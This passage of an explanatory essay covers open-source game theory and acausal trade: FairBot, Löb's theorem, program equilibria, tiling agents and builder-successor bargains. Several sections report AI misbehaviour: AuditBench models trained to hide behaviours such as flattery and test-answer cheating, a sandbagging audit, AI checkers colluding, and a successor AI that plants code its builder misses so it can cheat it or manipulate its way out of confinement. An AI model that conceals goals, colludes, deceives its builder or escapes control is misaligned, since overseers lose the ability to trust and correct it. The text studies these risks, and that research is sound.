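5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A ∧ B.

A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The argument doesn't depend on the programming language or on how the programmers wrote the code. The two FairBots can even use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot whose axioms include the inconsistency of Peano arithmetic will cooperate with one whose axioms include its consistency.

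The outcome depends on what a program does when it finds a proof. FairBot is also called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The reverse program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more generous than FairBot, because the same five steps work with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

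For several years nobody could prove what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settle the question for a particular version of Peano arithmetic that treats the labels "cooperate" and "defect" alike. Swapping the two labels throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another valid proof of the same length. Because the swap also reverses each move, the two programs must make opposite moves. No program can exploit DupocBot, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing.

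FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues count this as a defect, since CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway. Binmore had likewise argued that rational play includes exploiting bad play. So they propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against CooperateBot. A paperclip agent built this way wouldn't make staples for a staple agent that makes paperclips no matter what others do.

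### When the search for proofs has to stop

FairBot as described isn't quite a program, because nothing can look through infinitely many proofs and report that none of them works. Critch's version, FairBot_k, searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds nothing. If k is too small, two copies defect. To show that they cooperate when k is large enough, Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement with a number k in it, let □_n mean "has a proof of at most n characters", and let f be a function that grows fast enough. Then

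if ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then there is a number K such that ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

Critch derives a more general result from this about any two agents that each cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other will. If each agent lengthens its search when the opponent's code is longer, the two cooperate once their search limits are large enough. The agents don't have to be copies or use the same limit.

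Nobody knows how large the limits have to be. *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem and suggests starting by running the search in a weak proof system for two particular agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. PrudentBot is even harder to implement. To show that FairBot would defect against a defector, it has to prove that FairBot's own search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues explain that whether such a proof fits within the same limit as the failed search depends on an unsolved problem about proof length.

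Even a finite proof search of this kind is far too slow to run in practice, so researchers work out what these programs do by reasoning about them. An acausal trader with limited computing power could not run FairBot on a model of its partner, so it and its partner would each need a faster way to find the proof.

### Cooperating by simulation

Running the opponent's program seems easier than proving things about it. A program could simulate the opponent playing against it and copy the opponent's move. But if two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, introduced in 2019, avoids this because it has a small probability ε of cooperating without running the simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies its move.

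When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without starting another simulation. Every simulation above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate. The chain averages 1/ε runs, or 20 if ε is 5%.

To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose Alice submits the ε-grounded FairBot and Bob submits a program that cooperates with it with probability q. Alice's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the standard payoffs, Bob gets

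1 − q + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below 1/2, Bob does best by cooperating every time, which earns him 2. If he always defects, he gets 3 when Alice's program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. This is more than 2 only if ε is above 1/2, so two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium when ε is above zero and at most 1/2. In the paperclip and staple trade, where cooperation brings much larger gains, the limit is 9/10.

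A defector can exploit the ε-grounded FairBot a fraction ε of the time, and can never exploit FairBot. But simulation is easy to carry out, and Cooper and colleagues note that it works on programs too opaque to prove anything about, such as large neural networks.

### Which programs cooperate with each other?

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, although they work so differently that they might not have. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it then cooperates too. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

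The table shows what the program in each row does when it meets the one in each column.

| | Exact copy | FairBot | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot | CooperateBot | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| **FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **PrudentBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates (adjusted version) | defects | defects |
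| **ε-grounded FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates (adjusted version) | cooperates | cooperates | defects, except with probability ε |

PrudentBot needs an adjustment because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates even with a defector. In Oesterheld's version, PrudentBot requires only that the opponent defect against a defector with at least some chosen probability. If ε is 10%, PrudentBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot when the required probability is 90% but not when it is 95%. Another program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. It achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot.

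Agents can therefore use any of these methods without agreeing on one in advance. Restricting trade to known partners is much less limiting than it appears from CliqueBot, because an agent that can analyse code can trade safely with partners quite unlike itself. Both agents still need each other's complete code.

### More players and more complicated deals

The original simulation method works poorly with more than two players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and for small ε the number of simulations can grow without limit. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this but makes it hard to know whom to punish.

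Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-player game, whose players are here called a referee and two workers. A worker can cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives that worker 8 and the others nothing. The referee can leave the workers alone or transfer 3 from one to the other. If both workers cooperate and the referee leaves them alone, everyone gets 6. Defection is unprofitable only if the referee transfers 3 away from the defector and the other worker also defects, which leaves the defector with 5. But if the referee's program simulates one worker and he defects, the program cannot determine whether he defected first or was punishing the other worker.

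In their solution, the programs simulate a repeated game that never takes place. Each program randomly chooses how many earlier rounds to simulate, simulates everyone's moves in them, and responds to the full history. No simulated program can detect how many rounds come after it, so none can safely defect on the last one. If the programs all use the same random numbers, they can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff. These are almost all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

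Agents who have never been in contact have no shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that without them, no simulation-based method can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. They do prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. The standard prisoner's dilemma and the trade in paperclips and staples both have this form. Simulation can therefore support lopsided splits of the gains in these games too, so agents still have to choose which split to aim for.

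### Experiments with readable code

People first tested these ideas with programs they wrote by hand. In 2013, Alex Mennen posted results on the discussion site LessWrong from a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs could see each other's source code. In 2018, Oesterheld wrote up a test of the ε-grounded FairBot in a tournament of this kind. Later researchers have used language models to read the code, write it, or prove what it does.

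Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. All the models did worse on programs that use randomness. This is easier than FairBot's task, because the opponent's behaviour is fixed and the model doesn't have to reason about a program that is reasoning about it.

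In a second experiment, copies of the language model Kimi K2 played each other by writing programs. Each pairing had ten runs of ten stages. At each stage, each agent wrote a program to play ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. Each agent could see its opponent's code from the previous stage, and the programs could read each other's current code while running. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest to use deception where it helped.

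The programs read their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. The deceptive agents exploited the honest ones slightly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent spread. The pure payoff maximisers took over in the coin game, but in the prisoner's dilemma honest and deceptive agents were each stable once they were common.

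We can learn little about acausal trade from these results, because the agents played repeatedly and could reward or punish behavior they had seen. They largely stopped reading code when they had that option. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study in which agents trained by trial and error failed to reach cooperative equilibria even though they were transparent to each other.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to the other's. In three simple games that give both players the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In a harder game about gathering food on a grid, their performance was unstable and got worse towards the end. Players who always receive the same payoff have no reason to cheat, so this tests whether readable code helps agents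 coordinate but not whether it helps them trust each other.

Duclaux and colleagues studied temptation directly, using one-shot prisoner's dilemmas between fixed programs. They worked out what every pair in a library of eight programs does and had the proof assistant Lean check the results, except for two pairings that depend on the unsolved problem about proof length. Language models wrote most of the formalisation, which runs to about 159,000 lines, but Lean checks each step, so the results are no less reliable.

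In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. The game between the eight programs has three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, both always defect and get 0. In the third, each player chooses at random among three programs, both cooperate 11 times in 18, and each gets 1.5 on average.

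In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot at least one ninth of the time. Suppose they otherwise use CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which treats each program in the library the way that program treats CooperateBot. A program that always defects gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the others, so it averages more than the 2 from mutual cooperation if players use CooperateBot more than two thirds of the time. Another program, OBot, cooperates only with CooperateBot. It gets 2 from CooperateBot and 3 from TitForTatBot, so if CooperateBot's share is two thirds, TitForTatBot's can be at most two ninths. DupocBot has to make up the remaining ninth. A few agents that check their partners carefully, as DupocBot does, can therefore protect a population of more trusting ones.

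The researchers also simulated populations in which programs spread if they did better than average. Every randomly drawn population became fully cooperative, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium. With a larger library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. This is good evidence that cooperation can prevail among programs that meet often and whose owners copy successful programs. Acausal traders get no such feedback, so they would have to reach the cooperative equilibrium by reasoning.

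Duclaux and colleagues call this cooperation collusion because they worry that AI systems meant to check each other's work might cover for each other instead. They therefore wanted to know how much two programs must see of each other before they cooperate. In this part of the study, a program receives only the probability that its opponent is each of the eight programs. It cooperates if the opponent is likely enough to be one it would normally cooperate with. Transparency, measured from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove.

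Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs required a probability of at least 80% and the information was based on the opponent's behavior, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% needed a transparency of 0.14, or 0.07 if the information was based on how similar the programs' code looked. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. These figures apply to eight programs and assume one answer to the unsolved problem about proof length. Under the other answer, populations still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

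The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Suppose a player could replace any program it might submit with another that looks the same to its opponent but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, every equilibrium in which each submits a single program has the same outcome as an equilibrium of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both defect. An agent could know a great deal about its partner's code and still have no basis for trade if it doesn't know the part that decides whether the partner cooperates.

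## Do source code and motives reveal what a partner will do?

The known-partner restriction assumes that an agent can work out what a partner will do from the partner's complete source code and motives. FairBot and PrudentBot can do this with some partners, but no agent can do it with every partner.

### No method works on every program

Suppose a program called Oracle could read any agent's source code and always report correctly whether the agent will cooperate. Someone could then write an agent called Contrary, which runs Oracle on its own source code and does the opposite of whatever Oracle reports. Oracle would be wrong about Contrary, so Oracle cannot exist.

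Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide whether other programs have a given property if the property concerns only what they do and some programs have it while others lack it. The theorem applies to cooperating, but not to containing the word "cooperate", which anyone can check by reading the source code.

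Even a short, straightforward program can be hard to predict. Suppose an agent searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and cooperates only once it finds one. A partner could read its code and know its motives perfectly, but still not know whether it will ever cooperate. It will do so only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that since 1742.

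A deadline removes this difficulty in principle. If an agent that hasn't answered after a million steps counts as a defector, anyone can find out what it will do by running it for a million steps. But no method can predict all such agents much faster than by running them. If Oracle needed only half a million steps to predict any agent with this deadline, Contrary could run Oracle and still have time to do the opposite.

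Rice's theorem rules out only methods that must give the right answer about every program. CliqueBot avoids the problem by comparing source texts. Software engineers avoid it by writing in restricted languages, attaching a proof that a simple checker can verify, or limiting a program to few enough states that all of them can be examined. A checker can also return "don't know" in hard cases. FairBot treats "don't know" as "no", so it never cooperates with a defector, but it also defects against partners that would have cooperated if it cannot prove that they would.

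Agents in contact with each other can agree to write code that is easy to check, but an agent out of contact cannot send a proof along with its code or simplify the code on request. If it expects distant strangers to model it, it has some reason to keep its decision procedure simple, although it doesn't know which methods they will use. The trader can consider only programs that are easy to check as possible partners, but it gains little from this if most of the agents that exist have code that is hard to check.

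### Agents that simulate each other

When a program is too complicated to analyse, an agent can try running it. But simulating a computation step by step takes at least as many steps as the computation itself. If Alice and Bob each simulate all of the other's reasoning before deciding, each must take more steps than the other. That is impossible, so at least one of them never finishes. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this only because each simulation has a chance of being the last.

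At most one of two agents can simulate the other completely, and that agent needs more computing power than the other. Newcomb's problem assumes the predictor has this extra power. In an acausal trade, each agent has to predict the other, so the weaker one must predict a computation that it cannot run.

An agent that can't run its partner's code to the end may still be able to prove what the code will do. Suppose a program computes 7 to the power of a trillion by repeated multiplication and cooperates if the last digit is 1. Few machines could finish the multiplication, but the last digit is easy to work out. Since 7 to the power of 4 is 2401, every power of 7 whose exponent is divisible by 4 ends in 1. A trillion is divisible by 4, so the program cooperates. In the same way, a weak agent can predict a much stronger one if the part of the stronger agent's code that governs cooperation is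 simple enough to reason about, however much computation the rest of the code uses. Critch's proof-searching agents, which can have different search limits, are consistent with this.

Approximate prediction can also be enough. Suppose a partner predicts an agent's move correctly with probability a and then makes the move it has predicted. With the standard payoffs, an evidential or logical theorist expects 2a from cooperating and a + 3(1 − a) = 3 − 2a from defecting, so cooperating is better if a is above 75%. In the trade in paperclips and staples, the expected payoffs are 10a from cooperating and 11 − 10a from defecting, so accuracy above 55% is enough. These figures assume that errors are equally likely whichever move the agent makes. An agent that can work out where the approximation fails can, like Contrary, defect exactly when its partner expects it to cooperate.

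### Learning from what a partner does

Most agents learn about each other from behaviour and never see each other's code. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that even perfectly rational players can fail to predict each other this way, whatever learning method they use.

Their example is a version of matching pennies. Every day, players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, B buys A a prize, and if they differ, A buys B one. When every prize is a dollar, the game has a single equilibrium, in which both play heads half the time. Each player then knows the other's odds but can't predict the other's next move.

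Suppose A and B each play a penny heads or tails. A gets an ice cream cone if both play heads and a milk shake if both play tails. If the pennies differ, B gets a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who played heads. Neither knows how much the other likes these things. If A is confident that B will play tails, A will play tails too. But if B is good at predicting, she will foresee this and play heads, and A's prediction will be wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random.

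A rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose the game so far leads B to expect A to play heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if her tastes for the cone, the shake, the coke and the chips satisfy an equation that includes 0.127. If her tastes could lie anywhere within some range, the probability of this is zero, so on any given day at least one player is predicting badly.

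This argument works for players who think only about today's prize, but the theorem covers players with any degree of patience, in two-player games of pure conflict where every equilibrium requires both to randomise over all their moves. Each payoff shifts once by a small random amount before play begins, and each player learns only her own payoffs. With probability one, some player never learns to predict the other, and her forecasts remain substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. Foster and Young add that any finite game has some chance of the same failure if the changes to its payoffs are normally distributed.

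None of this counts against trading with known partners. The players in the theorem don't know each other's payoffs and can learn only from past actions, whereas the restriction requires an agent to know its partner's motives and code. When the prizes were dollars and both players knew what the other wanted, each could predict the other's odds. Prediction is also harder in matching pennies than in trade, because one player always gains by defying the other's prediction, as Contrary does, while two conditional cooperators both do well if each correctly predicts that the other will cooperate.

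The result is a bigger problem for a trader who hopes to trade without seeing its partner's code. Foster and Young discuss an earlier theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, in which players learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. Those players narrow down the possibilities by watching each other play. An acausal trader might well include the right program in its list of candidates, but it can't narrow the list this way because it never sees its partner's moves.

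### The Löbian obstacle

An agent should find it easiest to predict a successor that it designs itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve building agents very like themselves, which build others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Even in this case, a builder that accepts only proof has difficulty trusting its successor.

Part of the difficulty is that a successor is often worth building because it will think of things the builder hasn't. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, consider this problem vital for self-improving AI systems, since these may come to far surpass human intelligence. A builder that could list all its successor's actions in advance would hardly need the successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, therefore want the builder to rely on general properties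 of the successor's reasoning, a requirement Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Vingean principle.

Suppose the builder and the successor both use a formal system T, such as Peano arithmetic with some facts about the world added. Each takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. An action is safe if it either achieves the builder's goal or changes nothing important. Let S(a) be the statement that action a is safe. As before, □ means "has a proof" and ⊢ means "T proves".

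1. The successor acts only on proofs, and the builder can verify this from its code. So ⊢ if the successor does a, then □S(a).
2. Before building the successor, the builder wants to prove that its actions really will be safe: ⊢ if the successor does a, then S(a).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, the builder needs ⊢ □S(a) → S(a). In words, if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
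4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves S(a).
5. The builder can therefore approve the successor by this route only if T proves every action open to it safe, including actions the successor would never take.

Löb's theorem let two FairBots cooperate, but here it is an obstacle. A FairBot needs to prove only one statement about one opponent, while the builder wants a general guarantee that T's proofs are trustworthy. No consistent system of this strength can prove that about itself.

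The builder could use a stronger system. Let T+1 be T together with the principle that whatever T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T+1 can approve a successor that reasons in T, but that successor can only approve one that is weaker still. An agent that starts at T+100 can therefore have at most a hundred generations of successors. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any descending series of levels reaches the bottom after finitely many steps. The weaker successors are also less capable. For example, Peano arithmetic can prove that a Goodstein sequence, a procedure on whole numbers, ends from any particular starting number, but it can't prove that the procedure ends from every starting number, which the system one level up can prove.

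One repair uses an endless series of systems in which each trusts the next and none trusts itself. The simplest version fails because the first system can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in the second by raising the number of every system mentioned by one, so it ends up trusting itself and becomes inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this by letting system number n trust the next one only if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. The agent can check any particular n but cannot prove the condition for all n, so it can no longer translate all its proofs this way. Every successor now keeps at least the full strength of T, but the agent also concludes that some n does encode such a proof, and so believes that set theory is inconsistent.

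In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, each agent's axioms include a number k with no specified value. An agent may trust its successor's proofs as long as k is above zero, but the conclusions then hold only for k − 1. Someone outside the system can choose a k large enough for any number of generations, but it isn't clear what k would mean to the agent itself. They regard such constructions as technical workarounds that only partly solve the underlying puzzles.

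People trust their own future reasoning without proving anything about it. An agent that weighs probabilities can do the same, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. Demski and colleagues build on this observation with agents that follow updateless decision theory, the version of logical decision theory in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

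Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, with an action for every situation it might face. They assume that a policy's success depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification can be matched by one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes everything in advance, leaving no later decision to trust.

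An agent that decides each action separately is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for one of each, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. If it expects its other self to choose red, it chooses red too. The corresponding theorem has to assume that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself in this way, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then look for weaker assumptions, and they present all their results as sketches.

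The assumption about outward behaviour also fails when partners read code. An agent that trades with CliqueBots would lose them all as partners if it rewrote its own code, even if its behaviour did not change.

### The same motives, different choices

Knowing a partner's motives doesn't guarantee knowing its code, or vice versa. A paperclip agent that follows causal decision theory has the same motives as one that follows evidential decision theory, but the causal agent will never make staples for a distant partner.

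Agents who accept acausal trade disagree about a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Demski and colleagues explain that if the coin lands on heads, causal and evidential theorists who want only money refuse to pay, since they now know that paying is a pure loss. An updateless agent with the same motive pays, because before the toss a policy of paying is worth $45 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

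Some acausal trades have the same structure. Two distant agents could both gain if whichever of them turns out to have plenty of material helps the other. Once an agent learns that it is the rich one and that its partner has nothing to offer, helping brings it no benefit, so an agent that follows evidential decision theory would stop helping. Someone who knew only the agent's utility function could not have predicted whether it would help.

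### Looking for motives in a neural network

An agent can also have a partner's complete source code without knowing the partner's motives. Training sets the billions of numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour. Anyone who has all these numbers has the network's complete source code and can run it, but none of the numbers is labelled as a goal.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a goal hidden in such a network. They took a language model that had learned to earn high scores in ways its trainers didn't intend, and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, and three found it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who recount this result in *AuditBench*, note that human teams are hard to recruit and can't repeat the test once they know the answer. They used a language model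 as the investigator instead, which let them run the test thousands of times.

They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained every model, using either a milder or a stronger form of training, not to admit to its behaviour. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could question each model at length before making ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

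| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Ready-made test conversations from an auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

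The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or altered the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. The success rate averaged 22.2% on the hardest models, which had this stronger training and had learned from example conversations. No tool improved on plain conversation with these models by more than 2.1 percentage points.

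Inspecting the internals was sometimes very useful. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. In other cases, the investigator had the evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool picked out internal features related to programming problems and their formats, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

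These success rates may depend as much on the investigator as on the models. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap between what tools reveal and what investigators make of it may narrow as investigators become more capable. But they deliberately trained in narrow behaviours, which may be easier to find than goals that emerge more diffusely, and ten guesses is a generous allowance. Human auditors have also struggled to tell whether models were hiding their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors with access to the models' internals classified only one of five correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models.

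A trader that had all of a network's weights might not need to know its motives. The trader could run the network on exactly the information it will have when it chooses, and see what it does. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so the halting problem doesn't arise if the length of its answer is limited. If the network makes random choices, repeated runs would reveal the odds. But the trader would have to reproduce the network's situation closely, since many of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* appear only in particular circumstances. If the trader knows the circumstances only roughly, it has to judge how the network would behave across all the situations it might be in, which requires knowing the network's motives.

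## Can a builder trade with a successor it builds?

If the known-partner restriction allows trade with anyone besides copies, a successor ought to qualify. The builder has the successor's complete code before the successor does anything. The builder can run that code in any circumstances it can simulate, and if it doesn't like the result, it needn't release the successor.

### The bargain

Suppose a builder that cares only about staples has created an agent that cares only about paperclips. The agent is switched off, and the builder can delete it. If released, the agent will become far more powerful than the builder and can use all the resources within its reach as it likes. The builder would settle for half of those resources, so it decides to release the agent only if the agent will later hand them over.

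Both gain from this bargain, since a deleted agent makes no paperclips and the builder could never gather such resources alone. But the successor is freed before it has to hand over any resources, and handing them over cannot cause a release that has already happened. A successor that follows causal decision theory will therefore keep everything. So will one that follows evidential decision theory in its usual form, because it already knows it is free and its choice gives it no further evidence about that. A successor that follows logical decision theory has a reason to hand over the resources, because the builder predicted its choice before deciding whether to release it. If that choice were to keep everything, the builder would have deleted it.

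Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in philosophy, is a human version of this. A driver who is very good at reading faces finds a man dying in the desert. She will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her from a cash machine when they arrive. Once they arrive, he would be better off walking away without paying, but if she can tell beforehand that he would do that, she leaves him in the desert.

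The exchange is acausal in only one direction. The builder affects the successor causally, by creating it, but what the successor does in return is connected to the builder's decision to release it only through the builder's prediction.

### Designing a reward instead

A builder that wants staples and writes its successor's code will find it easier to write a successor that makes staples than to trade for them. An alarm clock wakes its owner because it was built to, not in return for being wound. Likewise, if a successor rewards its builder because the builder made it that way, the design explains the reward without acausal trade.

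The two cases differ in what the successor does if it learns that the builder would have released it however it was going to act. A successor with a designed reward still benefits the builder, because it wants to or its code makes it do so, while one that was trading stops, because it was acting only in exchange for its release.

Trade therefore matters only to a builder that cannot choose what its successor wants. A search or training process may produce a successor with goals that nobody selected, and the builder can then decide only whether to release it. The builders that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study don't face this problem, because they and their successors share a goal.

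### Would the builder have acted differently?

Nate Soares, who wrote the paper on functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that bargains of this kind will almost always fail. He was answering people who hoped that an AI system with goals unlike ours might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies because agents that follow logical decision theory cooperate with each other. He thought this misread the theory, because such agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want.

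If someone puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem without trying to predict anything, a logical decision theorist takes both boxes, just as a causal theorist would. If a predictor does respond to what the agent will do, with accuracy a, taking one box brings $1,000,000a on average and taking both brings $1,000,000(1 − a) + $1,000. Even slight accuracy is therefore enough, since one box is better when a is above 50.05%. The important condition is sensitivity, meaning that one agent's choice would have differed if the other's had.

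A rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it cooperates whatever the other player does, so a logical decision theorist defects against it, as PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Soares allows one exception, when enough other players reward cooperation with rocks. Suppose a share s of the players an agent might meet are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the standard payoffs, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 2. An agent that defects against rocks gets 3 from each rock and 1 from everybody else, or 1 + 2s on average. An agent should therefore cooperate with rocks as long as they make up less than half the population. Soares thinks that few agents would insist on cooperation with rocks, and that their influence would be proportional to what they can offer in trade.

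Now suppose the builder reads the successor's code and can't follow all of it. It recognises something like logical decision theory and guesses that there is a 50% chance of getting half of everything. That gives it an expected quarter of everything, which may be better than waiting for a rival to release something worse, so it releases the successor. But it would have released any successor that looked the same, including one that was never going to share. The successor can work this out, and it gets twice as many paperclips by keeping everything. The builder's guess of 50% was far too high, because its willingness to act on that guess removed the successor's reason to share.

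The requirement can be put more exactly. Let r be the probability that the builder releases this successor if it is going to pay, and t the probability if it isn't. Paying a share s leaves the successor with 1 − s, so it prefers to be a payer when r(1 − s) > t, which means

s < 1 − t/r.

| Builder releases a payer | Builder releases a defector | Successor will pay up to |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | nearly everything |
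| 90% | 10% | 89% |
| 90% | 45% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | nothing |

By this reckoning, a builder that inspects its successor poorly still gets a small share of resources. Soares considers a request for a single star system, roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in reach, which is so little that the two release rates would barely need to differ. He thinks even this would fail, because the successor can investigate the builder afterwards. The table is for a successor that never learns how good the inspection was. If it can find out, its best policy is to give resources only to a builder that really did read it correctly. A successor that sees from the records that the builder was looking at the wrong part of the code can become extremely confident that its release didn't depend on its choice. Reaching odds of 10²⁴ to one takes about as much evidence as correctly calling eighty coin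 tosses in a row, and Soares thinks a vastly more intelligent agent could feasibly get that much with a star system at stake.

The successor needs to know whether its builder would have decided differently about its code. It can't tell this from the fact that builders approve trustworthy agents more often than untrustworthy ones, because that is an average over other agents.

The successor has a reason to be easy to read, since the builder may never release an agent it can't read. It has a stronger reason to look easy to read while planning to keep everything. If it can alter its own code, it might add a small component that a more capable reader will find but the builder will overlook, and then cooperate only with readers that find it. It could then keep trading with sophisticated partners elsewhere while cheating its builder. Some of those partners might refuse to deal with it on principle,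 or might be unable to follow the extra code. Soares doubts that trade with them would be worth half of everything, though he admits he doesn't know how much obscurity would serve the successor best.

A builder that can see whether the successor will keep the bargain still faces other problems. It must make its decision depend on how large a share the successor offers, or the successor will offer as little as possible. If several builders have similar successors ready, one builder may accept a smaller share and get the deal. The builder must also find the part of the successor's code that specifies what the builder will receive, and confirm that it describes the right thing. An agent that agrees to make "diamonds" may have a concept that matches the builder's in every case the builder thought to test but in few others. Soares also expects that a sufficiently capable AI would manipulate its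 way out long before any of these questions arose.

### Does anyone who can check the promise need it?

Soares then argues that a builder able to overcome all these difficulties does not need the bargain. To accept a promise of a good future, the builder must be able to define a good future precisely, recognise that definition inside the successor, and verify that the successor will act on it. Doing good things because of a bargain is a more complicated property than simply doing them. A builder that can verify the more complicated property should therefore be able to verify the simpler one, and should build a successor that simply does good things.

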